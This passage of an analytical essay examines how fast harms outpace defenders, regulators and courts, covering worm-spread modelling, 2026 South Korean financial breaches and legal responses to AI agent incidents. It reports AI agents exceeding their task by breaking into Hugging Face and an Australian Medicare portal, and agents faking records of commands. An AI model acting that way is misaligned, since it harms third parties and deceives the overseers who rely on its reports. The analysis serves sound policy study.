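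Alarms and authority to act can prevent the release of private information or a death, but even a fast response cannot reverse either one. People therefore cannot reverse the damage from every brief episode. How much this matters depends on which secrets an agent can read and which machines it can control.

A single incident can also cause several of these harms, and undoing one does not undo the others. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had first sent a copy to a stranger, Railway could still have restored the database, but the stranger would have kept the copy.

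## When a faster attacker wins without acting for long

Schwartau's inequality gives the length of a defender's exposure, but the damage also depends on how the harm develops during that time. Suppose a company halves its response time, T.

If a thief sends a false payment every minute until someone cuts off his access, the loss is proportional to the response time T, so halving T halves the loss. But if the harm finishes before anyone responds, halving T may achieve nothing. A program that copies everything it wants within 30 minutes does the same damage whether the company responds in 10 hours or in 5.

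Harm can also grow in proportion to its own size. The thief in the invented wholesaler example used each customer he deceived to reach more customers. If the harm has a doubling time of d and the response takes time T, the harm doubles T/d times before containment, reaching 2^(T/d) times its initial size.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that a steady harm costs €20,000 an hour, a thief takes €200,000 at an even pace over 30 minutes, and a growing harm starts at €1,000 and doubles every hour.

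| Loss if the response takes | 10 hours | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | €200,000 | €100,000 | €5,000 |
| Theft that finishes in 30 minutes | €200,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Harm that doubles every hour | €1,024,000 | €32,000 | About €1,190 |

A company worried about the 30-minute theft could spend heavily on cutting its response time from 10 hours to 5 without reducing its loss. With the growing harm, responding in 9 hours instead of 10 saves €512,000, half of the total.

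Growth depends on the ratio of the response time T to the doubling time d, so even a slow-growing harm can become large if institutions respond slowly. With a doubling time of 10 minutes, a harm grows 64-fold during a one-hour response and 4,096-fold during a two-hour response. An epidemic that doubles every 3 days spreads far more slowly, but it grows 1,024-fold if the authorities take 30 days to contain it. Real epidemics slow down as people recover or avoid one another, so the formula fits the early weeks best.

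If an attacker doubles its pace, the defender has to halve T to keep the loss the same, whether the harm is steady or growing. If T stays the same, a steady loss doubles, while harm that would have grown 64-fold grows 4,096-fold.

Harm that builds at a steady rate usually stops when the attacker stops, so a brief attack causes little of it. An attacker who acts for only a few minutes does the most damage by causing harm that is complete before anyone responds or that keeps growing after the attacker stops.

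### A worm that doubled every 14 minutes

An attack can't keep doubling forever, because it eventually runs out of victims. On July 19, 2001, the worm Code-Red v2, a program that copied itself between computers without human help, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated similar worms to find out how fast a defence would have to be. They measured reaction time from the infection to when the block took effect, including the time needed to warn all participants, so it corresponds to T.

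They borrowed a standard model of infectious disease. If i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. With their settings for Code-Red, an infected machine reached a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. While few machines had the worm, the number therefore doubled about every 14 minutes. The term 1 − i slows the growth as the worm runs out of machines to infect.

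Luck early in an outbreak made a large difference. Over 100 simulations, the worm reached an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours, but about 80 per cent in the fifth-worst run. Moore and colleagues judged defences by the fifth-worst run because a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours.

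They first assumed that every machine on the internet took part, and compared two ways of blocking the worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to have the worm. It was completely effective only if each machine was blocked within 20 minutes of infection, about the time an infected machine needed to find its next victim. If blocking was faster than that, each infected machine passed the worm to fewer than one other on average and the outbreak died out, but if it was slower, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine.

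Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm. One warning is enough to stop every copy, so defenders had two hours to respond, during which the worm doubled almost nine times. But if every copy looked different, filtering would do no better than blacklisting, and defenders would have only 20 minutes. This weakness may matter more now that AI agents can rewrite a tool after a defender blocks it.

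Defenders using filters had 18 minutes to hold a worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red to a tenth of the vulnerable machines, and two minutes if the worm was a hundred times as aggressive. The tenfold increase in speed cut their time to roughly a tenth, as the ratio of T to d would predict.

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone took part, but kept the two-hour reaction time. They used a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001. When three quarters of the networks filtered traffic to and from their own customers, Code-Red still reached over 25 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all traffic passing through them, it reached less than 5 per cent. Those 40 were about a third of 1 per cent of all networks, but they were on 99 per cent of the routes between networks with vulnerable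 machines.

With the 100 best-connected providers taking part, covering 99.7 per cent of routes, a worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red still infected at least 18 per cent of the machines. Even filters that reacted in under a second couldn't prevent this, because the worm spread through the remaining 0.3 per cent of routes. Once a harm grows that fast, a quicker response can't make up for a gap in coverage.

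The exact times are specific to the internet of 2001 and to a worm that chose its targets at random. In the model, every attempt on a vulnerable machine also succeeds immediately, so the worm spreads faster than a real one would. A modern estimate would need new measurements of how many machines share a weakness and how well they can reach one another.

People responded to the Code-Red worm much too slowly to stop it. Most of the affected machines had the patch after sixteen days, but thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Moore and colleagues assumed that human administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. Their simulated worm would have reached nearly every vulnerable machine in about six hours, so cutting the human response time from 24 hours to 12 would have protected almost none of them.

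### Adapting faster than the defender decides

John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, described conflict as a loop in which each side observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. The operations research society INFORMS (2010) traces the idea to the Korean War, in which F-86 fighters did surprisingly well against MiG-15s. Boyd concluded that the F-86's cockpit gave its pilot a wider view, so he could tell sooner where his opponent was and where the opponent might go next. A pilot who gets through the loop faster changes the situation before his opponent has responded to the previous situation.

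Suppose an attacking agent needs 30 seconds to change its approach after a failure, about what Microsoft and CrowdStrike observed, and a security team needs ten minutes to recognise and block each approach. The agent can try 20 approaches in the time the team takes to block one. A team that blocks them one at a time falls further behind the longer it works.

An attack on the South Korean bank KB Kookmin began at 11:19 p.m. on September 27, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). The bank classified it as routine abnormal traffic and blocked only the internet address it came from, and further attacks followed. The block probably delayed the attacker very little, because an attacker can route traffic through other addresses. Boyd would have called the bank's mistake one of orientation, since it observed the attack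 and acted on it but misjudged what it was.

Many of Boyd's readers think people overrate the importance of speed in the OODA loop. In *Shaping and Adapting*, Tremblay complains that readers have come to prize absolute speed over relative speed and effectiveness. *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) reproduces a passage about people who react very quickly but are surprised every time, because they keep acting on the same mistaken picture. This describes some AI agents well, such as those that took 148 actions against a university database over about 16 hours and never gained control of it. In *The Weakness of OODA* (2021), Cavanaugh objects that the loop is about tactics, and that devotion to it makes people aim for speed and overlook their other options.

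Defenders can also take measures that work no matter how often the attacker changes approach, such as unplugging a server. Another is to have a service refuse every request outside a user's assignment. Eurasia Review recommends this because the refusal doesn't have to wait for anyone to identify the attacker. Adapting faster therefore helps an attacker most when the defender blocks one approach at a time.

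The loop also assumes two sides that are responding to each other. In a theft that lasts five minutes, the defender may not observe anything before the thief leaves, so there may be no contest to win. *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) adds that the theory needs one or a few distinct adversaries. When there are many, each responds to the crowd as a whole and not to any particular opponent.

### Many brief attacks at once

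An attacker can overwhelm responders by launching many attacks at once, even if each attack is brief. Suppose a country has ten response teams that work around the clock in shifts and need 20 hours per case, so they can clear 12 cases a day. If an attacker launches 300 attacks at once, the teams need 25 days to clear them, and the last victims wait more than 24 days for anyone to start, even if each attack lasted five minutes. On average, a case is finished about 13 days after the attack. If the same 300 attacks arrived evenly over two months, at five a day, victims would hardly wait.

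The teams can reduce the damage by taking the worst cases first, but they may have to investigate a case to find out how bad it is. They can also work faster, but even at 10 hours per case the queue takes 12.5 days, which is far too long for a victim whose harm doubles daily.

Events in South Korea show how a cluster of attacks strains responders. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, counted 40 reported breaches at 37 firms between September 30 and November 3, 2026, according to SBS's *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만 건…10억 원 자금 탈취도*. Ten of the firms were electronic payment companies, the largest group, and four were banks. Intruders took about 473,000 records and about 1 billion won ($745,000). The money came mostly from small payment, online lending and cryptocurrency firms.

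Nobody has established that all 40 were AI attacks, as Eurasia Review points out. Regulators suspected AI agents in the first 16 cases and were still investigating whether one group was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). An FBI advisory of November 13 described attackers misusing agentic security-testing software against South Korean financial institutions, which supports the suspicion in general but doesn't establish whether AI agents were involved in any particular one of the 40 cases.

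South Korean financial firms also faced simultaneous attacks before this wave. AhnLab's *September 2025 Security Issues in Korean & Global Financial Sector* (2025) reports that the ransomware group Qilin breached 28 of the country's asset managers at once.

Forty reports in five weeks is slightly more than one a day, which the ten imaginary teams could easily handle at 20 hours a case. But real cases can take much longer. After the brokerage Daishin Securities detected suspicious access on October 17, it and the state-run Financial Security Institute spent ten days going through more than 60,000 signals disguised as normal traffic before they could confirm a leak, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. If each of the 40 cases took a team ten days, ten teams would need 40 days, which is longer than the five weeks in which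 the reports arrived.

The responders were short of people. Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*, reports that the police had enlarged their team from 28 to 43 by October 9, when seven firms had confirmed leaks. Five days later 16 firms were affected, so the caseload had more than doubled while the team had grown by about half.

The Financial Security Institute, one of the responders, was then breached itself. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) reports that on November 9 the institute detected a breach of the website it uses to assess the security of financial firms. Officials said that some of the security information firms had submitted might have leaked. An attacker with that information could learn which firms were weak while the people who would normally help those firms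 were investigating their own breach.

The count of 40 depends on how thoroughly firms searched. The regulator had told 555 financial companies to inspect themselves by October 8, so some of the rise in reports may come from firms finding breaches they would otherwise have missed. The count could also be too low. In that inspection, 425 firms rated their security adequate in every category, and two weeks after the regulator published the results, three more companies reported breaches. First estimates of the damage were also unreliable. KB Kookmin first reported that 119 people were affected, and a closer review with the regulator raised the number to 2,210.

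Other figures suggest the increase went beyond finance. South Korea received 1,019 reports of personal data breaches from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges*. Many were not attacks, since staff mistakes caused a relatively large share of the public-sector cases. In Hong Kong, the privacy regulator received 113 of the year's 330 breach reports between October 1 and November 25, according to The Standard's *Data breach reports jump 48pc amid surge in cyberattacks* (2026). That is about two a day, compared with fewer than one a day earlier in the year.

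A wave of attacks delays responses only if it exceeds the responders' capacity. A national queue for help may barely affect a large bank with its own team, while a small lender that depends on outside responders could be at the back of it. The attacker also needs enough targets to be vulnerable at the same time, which is more likely when they share software. Korea JoongAng Daily noted that other companies using the same outsourced staff system as the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb could be exposed if the flaw was in the software.

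### Choosing the hour

An attacker who needs only ten minutes can choose a time when nobody is at their screen, while an attack that takes a week has to run through working hours.

When an attacker starts matters most if the harm grows over time. If security staff work only office hours, an attack that starts at a random moment goes unseen for about 15 hours on average. A harm that doubles every eight hours grows less than fourfold in that time. An attacker who starts just after five on a Friday has 64 hours before staff return on Monday, and the same harm grows 256-fold.

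Shinhan Bank, another victim of the South Korean wave, suffered an attack that began at 6:04 p.m. on Monday, September 28. The bank detected it 15 hours and 26 minutes later, at 9:30 the next morning, and further attacks led to the leak of more than 25,000 records. The timing suggests that the bank stopped monitoring at the end of the working day, though the published accounts don't establish who was on duty. Regulators listed a lack of 24-hour monitoring among the common failings they found at other financial firms.

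The attacks on Shinhan and KB Kookmin both began outside office hours, but this is weak evidence that the attackers chose those times. Most of the week is outside office hours, and two attacks at random times would both fall outside them 58 per cent of the time. Software that runs day and night would produce the same pattern without any planning.

Round-the-clock staffing or an on-call pager removes much of this advantage. An attacker who waits until the responders are handling someone else's emergency is harder to defend against, because the company may not know how busy the responders are.

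### Systems that spread the trouble themselves

A small attack can be enough to damage some systems widely, because the damage spreads without further action by the attacker. The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, studied accidents at nuclear plants, chemical works and ships, and described the most dangerous systems as both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't at first understand. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and can't be paused, failed parts are hard to isolate, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

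Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Uptime Institute's *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure* (2023) summarises his account, in which a plumbing problem, a stuck valve and an ambiguous indicator light put the plant out of control in 13 seconds and damaged the reactor core in less than 10 minutes. The operators couldn't pause the process to work out what was happening. A one-hour response, which would be excellent in computer security, would have come too late to prevent the damage.

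Tight coupling shortens the doubling time, and complexity lengthens the response time because people need longer to understand what they are seeing. Both raise the ratio T/d. Acting sooner can do harm if the operators have misunderstood the problem. When the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* caught fire on the Mississippi, the crew used water hoses, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, and the water spread the burning oil.

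Improvisation also helps less in tightly coupled systems. People running a loosely coupled organisation, such as a university, can often delay a task or find a substitute. In a tightly coupled plant, Perrow argues, most of the means of recovery have to be built in from the start. He allows for exceptions such as Three Mile Island, where the operators kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the purpose, one of which lasted for days.

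Perrow wrote about accidents, but an attacker who wants to start a cascade on purpose has to find a weakness that the operators have missed, in a system that even its designers don't fully understand. Perrow also stressed that such accidents are rare, and called them "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a page from a US patient-safety service, describes his theory as more pessimistic than its main rival, high-reliability theory, which studies how some organisations run dangerous systems with few accidents.

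Better organisation and technology can make a system less complex and less tightly coupled, as Perrow thought they had done for air traffic control. But safeguards also add parts, and more parts can interact in more ways. Perrow's publisher gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

A power grid is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. When one line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines. If that overloads them, protective equipment disconnects them too, and the failure can spread before control room operators understand where it began. By then, an attacker who caused the first failure could already have stopped acting.

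### Six hard cases

In each case below, the harm can outpace the response even if the attacker acts only briefly. The premise that fails in each case is the earliest one likely to fail, and later ones may fail too. The file-encryption case involves two kinds of harm: the encryption may finish before anyone responds, and the harm from being offline grows until the repair is done. A ransomware attack disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance for 64 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

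| Harm | How it develops | Premise that fails | What can still limit the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Can finish in minutes | Noticing, because the original files stay in place | Cancelling stolen passwords before anyone uses them |
| Payment fraud | Finishes with each payment that the thief moves on | Deciding, if the order to freeze the money comes too late | A bank's hold, or a freeze at the receiving bank |
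| Encryption of files | Finishes, then costs more for every hour offline | Noticing, because many victims first learn of the attack from the ransom demand | Clean backups that the attacker can't reach |
| Self-spreading code | Doubles, possibly within minutes | Stopping, because nearly every route has to close almost at once | Repairing machines one by one afterwards |
| Power grid failure | Spreads from line to line, sometimes within minutes | Deciding, because operators may not yet understand the fault | Restoring supply, if the equipment is undamaged |
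| Epidemic | Doubles over days | Noticing, if weeks pass before anyone recognises the outbreak | Containment within a few doubling times, though nobody can reverse the deaths |

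## How quickly regulators and courts can act

Hugging Face had no power to make OpenAI switch off its agents, but courts and regulators can give orders to other organizations. In a brief AI incident, they can require a company to report what happened, order someone to stop, and later punish those responsible or make them pay. A report may be due within 24 hours, an order to stop can take from a day to several months, and a verdict often takes years.

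### Deadlines for reporting

Six sets of rules can apply to AI incidents. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents, such as deaths, involving "high-risk" AI systems like those used in medical devices or hiring. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models, and a cybersecurity directive, NIS2, for organisations such as power companies and hospitals. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets a deadline for publicly traded companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for developers of the most powerful models.

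| Rule | First report due | What starts the clock | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of the incident | Has little to apply to until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, for companies that have signed it |
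| NIS2 | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Yes, through national laws, some of them late |
| SEC rule | Four business days | The company decides that the incident is material | Since December 2023 |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Since January 1, 2026 |
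| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or has good reason to believe it happened | From January 1, 2027 |

A company can meet any of these deadlines and leave the system running, because they only require it to notify someone.

Reporting deadlines also don't start until the company notices the intrusion, which took a median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations. After a 14-day delay, a 15-day deadline means the authorities hear about the intrusion by day 29, and cutting the deadline to 24 hours brings that forward only to day 15. The SEC's deadline starts even later, once the company concludes that the incident matters to investors. The company must reach that conclusion without unreasonable delay, but one that genuinely needs three weeks to assess the damage can still be on time.

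Some incidents fall outside the definitions. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only copies data probably does not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to meeting this definition. METR found faked records of commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). But METR called the faking small-scale, and OpenAI could argue that it showed no added risk of catastrophe.

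### The Medicare portal

A less destructive incident in Australia shows how reporting time limits work in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records.

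Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the break-in. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in UTC).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
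| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator find out | 93 |
| October 6 | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 110 |
| November 10 | The government accepts the findings of a rapid review | 145 |

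OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face attack. Detection took 55 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by August 15, almost four weeks sooner but still 58 days after the break-in.

No law required OpenAI to report the breach even then. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company waited four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).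 Many companies would probably have waited too, because early reports often contain errors and a late report embarrasses only the company that sends it.

The delays continued after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to an address for public reports of security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the claim the following Monday. About a week before the email, Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

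Services Australia has often been slow to report its own data breaches. Auditors examined 165 breaches that it reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The law allows only 30 days to assess a suspected breach, but iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after it knew.

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the victim might never have known about the incident without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Similarly, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during testing had not noticed. A rule that requires victims to report is useless when they don't know about the incident, and only requiring the developer to report can bring it to light. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations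 worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

A developer can report a hack faster if it monitors its models. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet improperly. This had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. This is one case, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, but it suggests that most of the 84 days were avoidable.

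The third of the rapid review's 18 recommendations is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That is weaker than Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's description of the recommendations as including mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Head Topics adds that companies that report in good time can expect some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a developer that finds its own agent's break-in would risk a penalty by reporting something nobody else has noticed.

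### Orders to stop

A US federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The applicant has to show, with sworn facts, that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and the order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. On February 22, 2010, Microsoft asked a court in Virginia for one against the unknown operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The judge granted it the same day. The order cut off 277 internet domains that the operators used to send instructions, and within three days most of the hijacked computers had lost contact with the operators.

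This is about as fast as a court can act, but Microsoft had spent months preparing the case, and the network had been running for over a year. The hijacked computers remained infected. The court could act against unidentified people only because a known company in its district controlled the domains. Before July 20, 2026, a judge could not have ordered OpenAI to switch off the agents attacking Hugging Face, because neither company knew whose agents they were.

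Courts take longer to issue an order when the other side contests it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent logged into Amazon accounts on behalf of their owners. Amazon won an injunction four months later, in March 2026. The appeals court then put the injunction on hold and heard arguments in June, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026), a software developer's survey of the law.

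Agencies can act faster than courts within their jurisdiction. On December 13, 2020, the security firm FireEye revealed that intruders had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. That night the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive telling federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions at once and report by noon the next day. But the tainted updates had begun to go out in March, about nine months earlier, and CISA had no authority to order the many private companies that used Orion to disconnect it.

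Recovering stolen money by court order can also be too slow. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a ransom in bitcoin on May 8, 2021, and the Justice Department seized most of the coins on June 7. Many thieves would have cashed out by then, but these criminals had left the coins where the FBI could reach them.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the maker of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before using these powers, the Commission would normally gather information, perhaps evaluate the model, and may open talks with the company. That process suits a model that stays dangerous for months, but not a run that lasts six minutes. The powers apply to models on the European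 market, so they probably do not cover an unreleased model in a company's own tests, which is where the Medicare breach began.

The US government acted faster in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. Alan Rozenshtein, one of its editors, calls export controls a de facto kill switch for AI models and objects that they come with serious due-process problems. Those problems are hard to separate from the speed, because a hearing protects a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order but takes time. Waledac's operators were also denied a hearing, but only for 14 days.

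### Inquiries after the Hugging Face breach

The FBI learned of the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed that its own agents were responsible, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The other American authorities took weeks to act. On September 9, 58 days after the agents' last recovered action, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through the disaster-management subcommittee he chairs. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1 and called its decision to continue testing "reckless".

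The inquiry comes too late to contain the breach, but the internal records that Hawley requested may establish what OpenAI knew and when, which METR's review did not cover. The inquiry may not lead to a law. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended AI safeguards in 2024 and that Congress has done little about them since.

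The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the probe in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and can seek civil penalties, but it has not said whether it has found any violation, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It later subpoenaed both companies for documents on their security incidents, their safeguards and some of their marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing material fits an agency mainly concerned with what companies tell their customers, but it is an indirect way to deal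 with a break-in at another firm.

### Crimes that nobody intended

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI anyway, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control.

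The comparison does not hold for intent. Robert Morris, a graduate student, deliberately released his worm to spread through other people's computers. He had not meant to crash them, but the appeals court held that prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access. The case also shows how slowly criminal courts work. The worm did its damage in about a day, and the jury convicted Morris nearly 15 months later.

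Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes both Ohm and Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charge under the present statute. Both can be right, because the law treats employees and AI agents differently. An employer is automatically liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this doctrine does not cover AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons.

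In Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr argue that prosecutors might not need to prove intent. They point to a provision of the CFAA with a recklessness standard, which they say might cover a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to a network. Voss objects that every relevant version of the offence requires intentional access first, and that recklessness matters only for the damage that follows. The wording of the provision supports Voss. The lawyers' argument therefore fails on the access requirement unless a court counts the model's purpose as the company's.

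Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, told CyberScoop that the first company whose agents broke out could plead ignorance, but that no company can after the third or fourth incident. This argument will get stronger with each incident. But knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular test will end in a crime. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a prosecutor would have to show that a company was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

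A civil suit has a lower burden of proof than a prosecution and can rest on carelessness. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares OpenAI's test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is part of the job and not a crime. The comparison is a fair answer to a criminal charge but a weaker one to a negligence claim, because a crash test is contained inside a building. Voss points out that OpenAI staff had co-written the paper that introduced ExploitGym. In its experiments, GPT-5.5 solved 210 tasks, 90 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one, so the OpenAI co-authors knew that models don't always follow the assigned route. The experiments also showed that OpenAI's ordinary safety filters blocked every attempted exploit, but OpenAI turned such safeguards down for the July test.

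On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The law removes one defence, but the nonprofit still has to prove the rest of its case, and it was not the victim. The victim, Hugging Face, has said it isn't taking legal action at present.

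Weil wants courts to treat developers of frontier AI like keepers of wild animals, who pay for any injury however careful they were, so that there would be no argument about fault. He would also make developers carry insurance from when they first use a model internally, since a breach can happen before any product exists. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* is sympathetic to strict liability but objects that damages only move money between two parties, and argues for a criminal offence as well.

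Australia is considering a similar measure, an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Britain has had an offence of this type for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Under such a law, a court doesn't have to establish what a machine or a manager intended, because it judges what the company did beforehand. The Medicare breach has so far led to no prosecution. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police said it was not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question remains open.

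### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long written about the "pacing problem", the growing gap between how fast technology changes and how fast the law adapts. He blames static rules written for the technology of their day, and legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adapt. The intent rules in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fit his first point, and the Senate's 2024 report, which has sat idle, fits the second.

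The gap Marchant describes, between inventions and statutes, lasts for years. Brief AI actions create a second gap, between an event and the official response to it. Australia has moved quickly by legislative standards and may have a bill within a year of the Medicare breach, but the agent broke into the portal in about an hour. Even a perfect statute passed years ago would not have let a judge or regulator interrupt it. The critics are right on this narrow point, since every order described above came after at least one full day of harm, and usually after months.

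Defenders of the law reply that interrupting events is a job for alarms and guards, and that the law applies earlier. The operator of a nuclear plant needs a licence before it starts the reactor, and an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft. In Schwartau's terms, licences and audits lengthen P, the time for which the protection holds, without changing D and R, the times needed for detection and reaction. If inspectors had checked that OpenAI's test machines could not reach the internet, the agents could have spent the same six weeks misbehaving on the message board without harming anyone outside.

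This is a good argument for a kind of law that mostly does not exist yet for AI. Several of the rules in the table require developers to publish or follow safety plans, but none requires a company to get a licence before it tests a dangerous model. The accord AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally" binding when asked, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

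Liability can deter harm even when courts are slow, because a company that expects to pay for its agents' damage in five years has a reason to build better test machines today. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If a firm worth €1 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing €100 billion of damage, the expected damage is €1 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only €10 million. It would rationally spend a hundredth of what the risk warrants on prevention. Compulsory insurance, as Weil proposes, would narrow this gap if firms could find an insurer to cover the full amount. Liability does little to deter criminals who rent servers under false names or spies whose own governments protect them.

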